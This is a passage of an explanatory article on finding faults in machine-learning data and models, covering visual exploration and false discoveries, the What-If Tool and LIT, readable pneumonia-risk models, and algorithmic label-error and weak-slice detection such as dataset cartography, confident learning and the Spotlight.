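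The paper gives strong evidence that its authors could use their own program to find real faults, but less evidence about other users. One outside expert praised the program, and the paper says its usability needs further study.

### The limit of tens of thousands

Dive keeps all the data in the browser's memory, so users of Google's demonstration website can load a file without sending it to a server, which helps with medical or financial records. But the browser also has to store, draw and animate every item. According to PAIR, Dive can handle up to tens of thousands of examples. *Sharing Facets Dive Visualizations*, a guide by the machine-learning consultancy RARE Technologies, gives the official limit as 10,000 records, fewer than the 16,281 in Google's own demonstration.

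The privacy protection ends when somebody shares the visualisation. Pomikálek recommends Dive partly because users can email a finished visualisation to colleagues as a single file. That file has to contain the records, since clicking on a dot displays them.

For larger datasets, the usual solution is to load a random sample. This preserves broad patterns but loses rare faults. A sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would have only a one in six chance of including the frog. If 100 records in a million are faulty, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one of them on average, and would miss them all 37% of the time.

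Another solution is to draw totals instead of individual examples. Vizdom, a data-exploration program from Brown University, handles hundreds of millions of records by drawing bars and heat maps. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) contrasts this with ModelTracker, which shows individual training examples. A bar chart of CIFAR-10 would scale easily, but it wouldn't show individual images, such as a picture of a frog.

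### Patterns that arise by chance

Anyone could see that the frog's label was wrong without a statistical test. But many findings from visual exploration are claims about people or things in general, such as "older customers spend more", and these can be false even if the chart is accurate. A random sample always has some accidental patterns, and someone who looks at enough charts will find them.

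The census data have 15 columns, including the income label, which make 105 pairs. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a relationship where there is none, so if none of the columns were related, about five pairs would still appear related. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁵, or 99.5%.

Splitting the data adds many comparisons and makes each one less reliable. With ten age ranges, seven marital statuses and six household roles, the session described above has 420 possible groups, averaging 39 people each. If 24% of people had high incomes regardless of group, the share in a group of 39 would typically differ from 24% by about 7 percentage points. Some of the 420 groups would therefore look strikingly rich or poor by chance.

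In *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) recall the statistician John Tukey's warning that treating exploratory findings as confirmed is "destructively foolish". Exploration is supposed to produce ideas for later testing, but in practice people often act on what they have seen.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often such findings are false. They recruited 28 university students who had taken introductory statistics and had some experience with data analysis. The students had up to 15 minutes to explore a dataset using linked bar charts and heat maps, and wrote down any observations they considered reliable.

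The data were artificial, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. Half the students saw data about customers of a shopping website, and half saw data about a sleep study. Each dataset had either 300 or 1,000 records. For each student, a program paired the columns at random, gave each pair a real correlation of random strength, and generated new records. Columns from different pairs were unrelated.

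The students reported 155 findings that the researchers could check. Zgraggen gives the results as averages per student, which correspond to these totals:

| What the student reported | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

On average, 62.5% of a student's findings were wrong, and nearly all the errors were reports of patterns that didn't exist. For the average student, 74% of reported patterns were false. When students said that two things were unrelated, they were almost always right.

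These figures depend heavily on how the researchers built the data. The shopping dataset had 12 columns, and only six of the 66 possible pairs were related, so someone who picked pairs at random and called them related would have been wrong 91% of the time. False findings should be less common in the census data, where age, marriage, education and income are all connected. Zgraggen warns that the error rate could vary greatly with the users, the tools and the data.

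Neither the number of records nor the students' own rating of their statistical knowledge had a significant effect on accuracy, but the experiment had only 28 students, so even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected.

False findings can also misdirect the rest of an exploration. One student wrongly concluded that people who fell asleep faster slept better. She spent the remaining time looking for things that might affect how quickly people fall asleep, a question she might otherwise have ignored.

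### Testing what people find

A confirmatory test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real pattern. The threshold should depend on how many comparisons the person made. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

It accepts the first k findings and rejects the others. Under its standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones at or below 5%.

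Zgraggen illustrates the problem with an imaginary charity worker who looks at ten years of random data on donors. In nine of those years, about half the new donors give again. In 2016, when the charity sent out USB drives as gifts, noticeably more do. The p-value for 2016 is 0.028, which would be significant in a single test at the 5% level. But because the worker compared ten years, 0.028 is too high if the other nine show nothing unusual. In that case, the p-value for 2016 would have to be 0.005 or lower.

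The researchers then applied statistical tests to the students' findings, using the data that the students had explored. This reduced the share of false discoveries from 74% to 11%, still about twice the intended 5%. The procedure had counted only the findings that students wrote down, which they had chosen because they stood out.

To count the other comparisons, the researchers watched recordings of the sessions with the students and used eye-tracking data to see which charts the students had compared. They identified 620 unreported comparisons, four for every reported finding. Including these in the correction brought the rate of false discoveries to about 5%, as did testing the reported findings on newly generated data.

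Both remedies are hard to use in ordinary work. New data can be expensive or impossible to get, and few people will record every chart they glance at. Zgraggen suggests software that infers the comparisons and keeps a running count. In a first attempt, a program guessed from the students' spoken words which of five kinds of claim they were making, and was right 68% of the time.

Charts could also show how uncertain their values are. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Odds and Insights* with a task in which participants' pay depended on their decisions across many comparisons. They found that displays of uncertainty can improve those decisions and lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction.

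When new data aren't available, an analyst can hold back part of the existing data, explore the rest, and test the findings on the held-back part. This leaves fewer records for each step, which makes real but weak patterns harder to confirm. The census data already come in two files, so an analyst could explore the training records and confirm findings on the test records. Google's demonstration instead opens the test set in Dive, so anyone who forms an idea there needs other records to test it.

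Checking a pattern against held-back records helps rule out chance effects of sampling, but not faults that both files share, such as the uncertainty about whose income the census label records.

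## Tools that query the trained model, 2018 to 2020

Facets Dive can display predictions saved in a table, but it can't run the model again. A user might notice that a model predicts low incomes for most widowed people, but Dive can't show what the model would predict for the same people if they were married. Google's *The What-If Tool* (2018) announced a way to find out without writing code. Previously, according to the announcement, users had to write a short program for the particular model.

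The What-If Tool stays connected to the trained model, so a user can change a value in a record and see the new prediction.

The What-If Tool treats the model as a black box, sending it inputs and reading its outputs without inspecting its parameters. It therefore works with almost any model that a Python program can run. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) write that they first intended the tool for journalists and activists, among others. But its audience turned out to be more technical, because users need a trained model and a dataset. On an ordinary laptop, the tool can hold about 100,000 records like those in the census data.

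### Editing a record

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a neural network and a simpler linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. Both are trained on the census records. They load 500 test records and pick a person about whom the models disagree. The linear model predicts a high income, but the network predicts a low one because its high-income score for that person is 0.336, below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

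This person has a capital gain of 3,411. When the researchers change it to 20,000 and run the network again, the score rises to 0.991. Another of the tool's functions gave a result that doesn't fit the conclusion that the score rises with capital gain and that a gain of zero would make a high-income prediction even less likely.

### The nearest counterfactual example

In these tools, the counterfactual for a given example is the most similar example for which the model makes a different prediction. If a model rejects a loan applicant, the counterfactual is the most similar applicant it accepts. For models that predict a number, Google PAIR's *Find a Counterfactual* defines "different" as a gap between the two predictions larger than a threshold the user can set.

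To find the most similar record, the tool needs a measure of distance. For a numeric feature with values a and b and standard deviation σ, the distance is:

d = |a − b| / σ

For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the two values are the same. Otherwise it is the probability that two examples picked at random from the dataset share a value:

d = Σ pᵥ²

Here pᵥ is the share of examples with value v. By default, the tool adds the distances for all features. The user can instead choose the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives large differences more weight.

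Under the categorical rule, a difference in sex adds (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.56, to the distance between two people in the census data, because about two thirds of them are men. A difference in occupation adds much less, because there are many occupations. If there were 14 equally common ones, it would add 1/14, or about 0.07, whether a manager was compared with an executive's assistant or a farm worker. The nearest counterfactual will therefore often have a different occupation.

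For the person with the capital gain of 3,411, the nearest record that the network classified as high-income belonged to someone who was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had a capital gain of 0.

The distance formula partly explains how such a record could be the nearest. A few very large gains make the standard deviation large, so smaller differences in gain add little to the distance. If one person in 200 had a gain of 99,999 and everybody else had none, the standard deviation would be about 7,050, and the difference between 3,411 and 0 would add only 0.48. But the formula doesn't explain why the network gave a person with no capital gain the higher score.

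### What the zeros did to the network

A partial dependence plot helps here. It shows how a model's output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The What-If Tool can draw one for a single record, or average the outputs over all n loaded records:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with the feature set to v)

The plot for capital gain showed that small gains above zero lowered the network's score and large gains raised it. A gain of zero was not strong evidence either way.

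The many zeros in the data account for this. About 90% of people have a capital gain of zero, and about 24% have high incomes. Even if everyone with a capital gain had a high income, more than half of the high earners would have a gain of zero. A zero is therefore weak evidence about income, and the network's prediction depends on other features, such as working hours. A gain of 3,411 puts a person in a much smaller group, which the network had learned to associate with low income.

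So the edit and the counterfactual are consistent. Raising the gain to 20,000 and lowering it to zero both move the person out of that group, in opposite directions. The counterfactual alone wouldn't establish this, because it also differed in age and working hours, while an edit changes one feature at a time.

A user could easily miss the dip because, for numeric features, the tool computes the plot at only ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and the highest. If gains run from 0 to 99,999, the first two values are 0 and 11,111, and the tool computes nothing between them. The user has to set a narrower range to see what happens at 3,411.

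The linear model can't have such a dip, because it multiplies the gain by a single weight. In Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, the average score of another linear model passes 0.5 at a gain of about 1,000 and then climbs steeply. A small gain therefore raises the score for a high income in one model and lowers it in another, although both were trained on the same census data.

### Scores for groups and cut-offs

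The tool also calculates accuracy and error rates for slices of the data defined by one or two features. Google PAIR's linear model misclassified about 18% of 5,000 test records. It predicted a high income for 28% of the men and 10% of the women.

Users can change the cut-off for each group and see the effect at once. To have the model predict high incomes for the same share of men and women, 16%, the tool set the cut-off at 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women. A man with a score of 0.7 would then count as a low earner and a woman with a score of 0.2 as a high earner. The model itself stays the same, but the new cut-offs cause more high-earning men to be classed as low earners and more low-earning women to be classed as high earners.

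These figures are unreliable for small slices. The demonstration by Wexler and colleagues included 161 women, of whom only 18 had high incomes, so missing one more of those 18 would raise the model's miss rate for high-earning women by almost 6 percentage points. Splitting the data by race as well as sex would leave even fewer people in each group.

### Two bugs that test scores had missed

Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher at a large technology company who used the tool on a model already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 test examples, edited some values by hand and then opened the partial dependence plots. The plot for one feature was flat for every example they checked, although they had expected that feature to matter a great deal.

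A plot can be flat without a bug, and training may have given the feature no weight because other features contained the same information. The researcher therefore checked the code and found a bug that had for some time kept the feature from reaching the model in live use. This was training-serving skew, like the fault in Google Play's recommendations, but the clue came from the model's responses instead of a comparison of two datasets.

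A software engineer found a different kind of fault by comparing two versions of a model. Both versions predicted a patient's health measurement from an earlier measurement, the time since then and other features. The older version's predictions were almost always higher than the newer one's.

The engineer then plotted the training data for both versions. In the older version's data, the value to predict was almost always higher than the earlier measurement, which wasn't true of the newer data. The code that prepared the older data had swapped the first and last measurements. If a patient's reading had fallen from 150 to 130, the model learned that a patient who starts at 130 will rise to 150.

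The error figures had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared the training, validation and test data. The engineer said the model "was just solving a different problem". The second model helped because it was trained on data without the mistake. If both models had used the faulty code, their predictions might have agreed.

These are successes that the tool's developers chose to report, so they don't show how often people find something when they use the tool. But in both cases somebody confirmed the suspicion in the code, so the findings themselves are reliable.

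### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

Querying a model only works if someone thinks of the right query. People discovered a now well-known fault in a medical model because they could read the whole model.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the methods produced written rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

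The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might send asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The team was sure that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew several ways to correct it. But nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so the team used logistic regression instead, where it could correct the asthma pattern by changing one weight.

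Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets with a type of model that is more accurate than logistic regression but still readable. If p is the probability of death, the model has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant β₀ sets the overall level of risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model had 46 curves and used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so 56 charts showed the whole model. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

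Anyone who goes through the 56 charts will see the one for asthma, even if they don't suspect a problem. A partial dependence plot of a neural network could also have shown the asthma effect, but somebody would have had to open that plot and find it strange. To find effects that involve two features, they might have had to look through more than a thousand pairs. The problem didn't show up in test scores, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

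The charts showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range that includes nearly all healthy people, but no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the data contained a 0, which meant that staff had either not measured the heart rate or assumed it was normal.

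Reading a model doesn't reveal the causes of what it learned. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves reflect correlations, and that some would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model. The asthma chart showed that the model lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but readers needed medical knowledge to connect this with intensive care.

Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how they would fare without it. The data contain little evidence of that, because few asthmatic patients went without the usual care. An expert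 therefore has to remove the asthma term or redraw it by hand.

### Edits that describe nobody

An edit shows how the model responds to a given input, even if no such input could exist. If a user changes the education in a census record from "Bachelor's degree" to "Doctorate" but leaves the separate education number at 13, the two features no longer match. If the model uses both, its prediction will reflect only the feature that was changed, and the user may conclude that education matters less than it does.

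The same happens with features that are merely correlated. Changing a husband's sex to female creates a female husband, and the training file contains only one. The model still outputs a score. With so few examples, that score depends mainly on how the type of model extrapolates from other records, so two equally accurate models could give very different scores.

Partial dependence plots make many such edits at once. To calculate the average score at age 17, the tool sets everyone's age to 17, including people who are widowed or have doctorates. The resulting curve therefore averages scores for plausible and implausible people, and the chart doesn't show them separately.

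The nearest counterfactual avoids part of this problem because it is a real record, but it may still describe a change the person can't make. DiCE, an open-source library, generates artificial counterfactuals instead, and its users can limit each feature to a range. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* points out that such limits aren't enough, because 20 is a possible age but a 22-year-old can't become 20.

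### The officer in the Boston police model

Students at MIT used the What-If Tool to study stop-and-frisk encounters by the Boston police. The city had published more than 150,000 records from 2011 to 2015. The students trained a linear classifier to predict whether the police searched or frisked the person in each encounter. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, as well as the officer involved and the date, time and place of the encounter.

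They had not planned to look closely at the officers. But when they ignored the date and time, the nearest counterfactual for many encounters differed only in the officer's ID. Changing the officer was enough to flip many of the predictions. They concluded that the officer was the most important input to the prediction, though age, gender and race were also important.

If changing only the officer's ID flips a prediction, the model uses the ID. Slices by race or gender would not have revealed this. But it is less certain that the officer is the most important input.

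The distance formula favours counterfactuals with a different officer. If 500 officers had made equal numbers of stops, a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance between two records. If 90% of the people stopped were men, a difference in sex would add 0.82, about 400 times as much. If either change alone could flip a prediction, the tool would therefore display the record with the different officer, even if sex had the larger effect on the score. Users who run the tool in a notebook could check this by supplying their own distance measure.

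The students also concentrated on encounters with scores close to 0.5, where small changes can flip a prediction. In Google PAIR's census walkthrough, changing a person's age from 42 to 48 raises the score from 0.472 to 0.510, which changes the prediction from low earner to high earner. If that model is a logistic regression, the same six years would raise a score of 0.05 only to about 0.058. Counting flips near the cut-off shows which features have some effect, but it's a poor way to rank them, and it would be better to compare the changes in score across all the encounters.

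An officer's ID could get a large weight in the model for reasons other than how that officer decides whom to search. An officer in a unit that looks for illegal guns will probably search more people than one who patrols a shopping street, even if both would act the same way in the same situation. The inputs that Wexler and colleagues list don't include the officer's assignment, so the ID could stand in for it. An officer with only a few recorded stops could also get a large weight by chance.

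Some of the edited encounters may have been impossible. If an officer always worked days in one district, the records contain no evidence of what that officer would do at night in another. The linear model still produces a confident-looking answer, because it adds the same amount for the officer in every district and at every hour.

Correlation also complicates the results on race. The students reported that being Asian was a significant disadvantage in the model and being Black a slight one. But editing a person's race does not change the officer or the place. If officers who conduct many searches work mainly in Black neighbourhoods, part of the difference between the groups would come from those two features, and editing race alone would not show it.

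The result is best treated as a reason to investigate the officers, not as proof that they differ in how they treat people. A more direct test, which wouldn't need a model, would compare officers who worked the same streets at the same hours and stopped similar people.

### Editing sentences

Text is harder to probe, because a sentence has no columns to vary one at a time. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a program that lets users rewrite a text and run a language model on it again. LIT can also generate variations automatically, for instance by substituting words. Its salience maps colour each word by its estimated importance to the prediction, which can suggest what to edit. The original version could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

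One test checked whether a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative interpreted the word "not" correctly. The model correctly classified all 56 test reviews containing the word. That result could be misleading, because if most of those reviews were negative, a model could do well by treating "not" as a sign of a negative review.

Tenney and colleagues edited a negative review: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The model rated the sentence strongly positive when they removed "not", and mildly positive when they kept "not" but changed "ultimate" to "worst". A model that only counted negative words would probably have rated "not the worst" as very negative, so this result, though from only one sentence, is some evidence that the model combined the two words correctly.

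They also tested a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, using sentences about jobs in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the person with that job, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones. Such edits avoid the problem of the female husband because a sentence about a female technician is ordinary, so a large drop in accuracy is clearly a fault in the model.

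In the LIT paper's last example, a model that summarises news stories wrongly wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook had been replaced as captain "by former captain". LIT searched the training data for the 25 texts with the most similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an item so that similar items get similar lists. The 25 texts contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times.

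Tenney and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data had made the model more likely to produce the phrase. That is plausible, but sports reports often mention captains, and finding similar texts doesn't show that they caused the error.

LIT has outlasted the What-If Tool, whose latest release dates from October 2021 according to RepositoryStats' *what-if-tool*. Google has renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool, and it now handles images and tables as well as text. Version 1.3, from October 2024, can help users debug prompts for large language models such as Gemini and Llama, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2024). Development seems to have slowed since, as the newest version in 2026 was 1.3.1, from December 2024. Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still describes the project as under active development by a small team, however.

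## Finding wrong labels and failing groups by algorithm, 2019 to 2023

With a visual tool, a person finds a fault only by opening the right chart, and a large dataset has too many charts to open them all. Collections like ImageNet are also too big for Facets Dive to draw. Users of visual tools asked for programs to flag outliers and weak slices automatically. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers published several methods that automate part of this search. They use a trained model's outputs to produce a short list of suspicious examples or groups, which a person then checks.

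### What a training curve averages out

Many developers look at training curves first. TensorBoard, the visualisation program for Google's TensorFlow library, draws them from numbers that the training program saves as it runs. Usually one curve shows the loss on the training set and another shows the loss on a validation set. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model has probably started to memorise its examples.

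Each point on the loss curve is an average, so it can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the model gives a probability of 95% to every correct label and 5% to every wrong one. The loss is about 0.05 on the correct labels and 3.0 on the wrong ones, so the average is 0.081, compared with 0.051 without the wrong labels. A curve that levels off at 0.081 doesn't look suspicious, because nobody knows in advance where it should level off. If the model then memorises the wrong labels, the curve falls further, just as it would if the model were improving.

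### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, keep a separate history for each example. After every pass through the training data, they note the probability p that the model gives to the example's recorded label. Over E passes, the example's confidence μ is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability σ is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

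σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)² ]

Here are three invented examples over five passes:

| Probability of the recorded label after each pass | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.02 | Easy to learn |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |

The map has a dot for each example, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Most examples are at the top left, in the easy region. The hard ones are at the bottom left and the ambiguous ones on the right. The dots bulge to the right at middle height partly because probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, so an average close to either limit leaves little room for spread. With a mean of 0.95 the standard deviation can't exceed 0.22, but with a mean of 0.5 it can reach 0.5.

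To find out what the regions contribute, the team trained RoBERTa, a language model, on different thirds of a dataset called WinoGrande. It has about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank and two possible answers. They tested the results on held-back WinoGrande sentences and on a similar test from another source:

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the other test |
|---|---|---|
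| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| The third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| The third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on a third of the data, chosen for its variability, gave a better result on the other test than training on all of it. But when the team used only the most ambiguous 17% or less, the model did no better than chance. Training worked again when they replaced a tenth of that 17% with easy examples. Selecting data this way saves no computation at first, because drawing the map takes a full training run.

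Wrong labels tend to be in the hard region. In one mislabelled WinoGrande sentence, Jason got into a financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed their fortune poorly. The answer should be Jason, but the recorded answer is Joel. To test whether confidence could reveal such errors, Swayamdipta and colleagues swapped the answers of 1% of the sentences and retrained the model. Confidence fell for those sentences, and a simple classifier using only confidence separated them perfectly from unaltered ones. The test was lenient because the altered sentences came from the easy region, where wrong answers stand out most.

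The real labels were harder. The classifier marked 31 WinoGrande sentences as probably wrong, and about 15,000 of the 500,000 examples in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample again without seeing the recorded answers. They judged 67% of the marked WinoGrande sentences to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unmarked ones. For SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. (The paper gives the sample as 50 marked and 50 unmarked examples from each dataset, which can't be right for WinoGrande, where only 31 were marked.)

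The list is a good place to start, but it probably misses most of the doubtful examples. In SNLI, 76% of the marked examples is about 11,000 doubtful examples, while 4% of the other 485,000 is about 19,000. The second figure is very rough because the 4% comes from a sample of about 50.

### Confident learning on six images

The confidence in a data map comes from a model trained on the label being checked, and a model can memorise a wrong label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, avoid this with cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, train a model on three, and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. They repeat this for each part, so every example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label.

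Suppose the method has produced these probabilities for six images:

| Image | Recorded label | Probability of cat | Probability of frog | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | Cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | Cat |
| 3 | Cat | 0.15 | 0.85 | Frog |
| 4 | Frog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Frog |
| 5 | Frog | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 6 | Frog | 0.74 | 0.26 | Cat |

The program first sets a threshold for each class. For cats, it takes the three images labelled "cat" and averages their probabilities of being a cat: (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.65. For frogs, the same calculation gives (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.26) / 3 = 0.52.

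An image then counts as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, it counts as the class with the highest probability. Image 3 has the label "cat" but counts as a frog, because its frog probability of 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.52. Image 6 has the label "frog" but counts as a cat. Image 5 reaches neither threshold, so the program leaves it out, although the model gives "cat" the higher probability. A list of every disagreement between label and prediction would have included it.

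The thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class. If it gave every image a high probability of being a cat, the threshold for cats would also rise, and only images with an unusually high probability would count as cats.

The results go into a matrix of counts:

| | Counts as a cat | Counts as a frog |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled "cat"** | 2 | 1 |
| **Labelled "frog"** | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row covers only two of the three images labelled "frog", so the program scales its two cells up to 1.5 each. The cells off the diagonal then add up to 2.5, an estimate of how many of the six labels are wrong. Six images are far too few for a reliable estimate.

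The program ranks the suspect images by subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded label. This gives −0.70 for image 3, −0.48 for image 6 and −0.20 for image 5. A person checking the list would start with image 3.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the counts can be exactly right even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, provided that no inaccuracy moves a probability to the wrong side of its threshold. The proof assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. This allows for people mislabelling a leopard as "jaguar" more often than as "bathtub", but it also implies that a blurred photo of a leopard is no more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one, which is unrealistic.

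They tested the method by changing 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs with the mislabelled frog. In one version of the test, the method flagged 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 10,000 wrong labels among 50,000 images, that means it flagged about 12,800 labels, of which 8,600 were real errors and 4,200 were false alarms, and missed another 1,400 errors. Deleting every flagged image before training still raised accuracy on the test set from 78% to 91%.

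On ImageNet, the largest counts off the diagonal showed problems with the classes, like the duplicate sunglasses classes that Alsallakh and colleagues had found with Blocks. For instance, the class "maillot" (a swimsuit) appears twice, and the method counted 539 images labelled "tub" as "bathtub". Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 suspect labels by eye. In 58% of cases, the label was wrong, the image showed several things, or the classes overlapped. The method is available in cleanlab, an open-source Python library.

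### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Wrong labels in a test set distort the scores that people use to compare models. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used datasets for such labels using confident learning (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then checked the suspected errors.

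Five workers checked each suspect item. They saw the image, text or sound alongside clear examples of the recorded class and the class the program suggested, then chose one of the two labels, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Dataset | Contents | Checked suspects that were errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
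| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Players' sketches | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Messages from discussion groups | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
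| AudioSet | Sound recordings | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. The errors in CIFAR-10 include a frog labelled "cat", like the one Wexler's team found by browsing. The study used validation images for ImageNet, whose test labels aren't public. For the two largest collections, Amazon Reviews and QuickDraw, the workers checked only a sample.

"Error" has a broad meaning here. Most workers chose the program's suggested label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet. For another 597, most thought that both the suggested and original labels applied. For the rest, most chose neither label or there was no majority.

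The workers saw only the suspects, so the rates are too low if the program missed errors. To estimate how many it missed, experts reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that were not on the list, one from each class. They spent about 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' five. They found something wrong with 16% of these images and 41% of the suspects they reviewed. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20% than to 6%. But both labels applied to more than half of that 16%, and only 3.2% clearly needed the other label.

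These label errors matter very little when choosing a model for ImageNet as a whole. The ranking of 34 published models hardly changed when the researchers removed the errors. But on the images with a clear replacement label, correcting the labels changed the ranking a lot. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. The large networks had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

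These images make up 2.9% of the ImageNet data after the unclear cases are removed. If they made up 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate overall than the larger ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the test set before choosing a model, especially for company data, which are often messier than ImageNet.

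The reversal may partly result from how the study selected the images. A ResNet-50 had produced the list of suspected label errors, so the only replacement label an image could get was the one that network had predicted. Networks that make similar predictions to ResNet-50 would tend to do well on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 came second, just behind ResNet-18. A fairer comparison would need images that people had chosen and corrected without using any of the models being compared.

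### A spotlight on high losses

A model can also fail on a whole group of examples whose labels are correct. If the data have a column that defines the group, such as age or country, a program can compare the groups' error rates. Photograph datasets usually have no column for bad lighting or an odd camera angle, so slice discovery methods look for such groups in the model's embeddings, on the assumption that similar examples have similar embeddings.

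d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search for a region where the average loss is high. They use the embeddings from the last hidden layer of the network, just before its output. Their spotlight is a ball with its centre at a point μ, and each example i gets a weight that depends on its distance from the centre:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

An example at the centre has a weight of 1, and one outside the ball has a weight of 0. A larger τ makes the ball smaller. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, the program moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss:

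Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum size S, the ball could shrink to the single worst example. The search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and gradually shrinks it. To find another group, the program lowers the losses of the examples it has already found and searches again.

The user has to choose S. When S was 0.1% of the data, d'Eon and colleagues found it hard to see what the examples had in common. At 10%, the ball included too many examples that the model handled well. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

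They tried the method on a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. One spotlight, a region of high average loss, contained reviews in Spanish. The model consistently rated these as negative because it had trained only on English, a weakness the team had not expected. Sorting the reviews by individual loss instead gave a list made up almost entirely of reviews whose star rating contradicted the text, which suggested that their labels were wrong.

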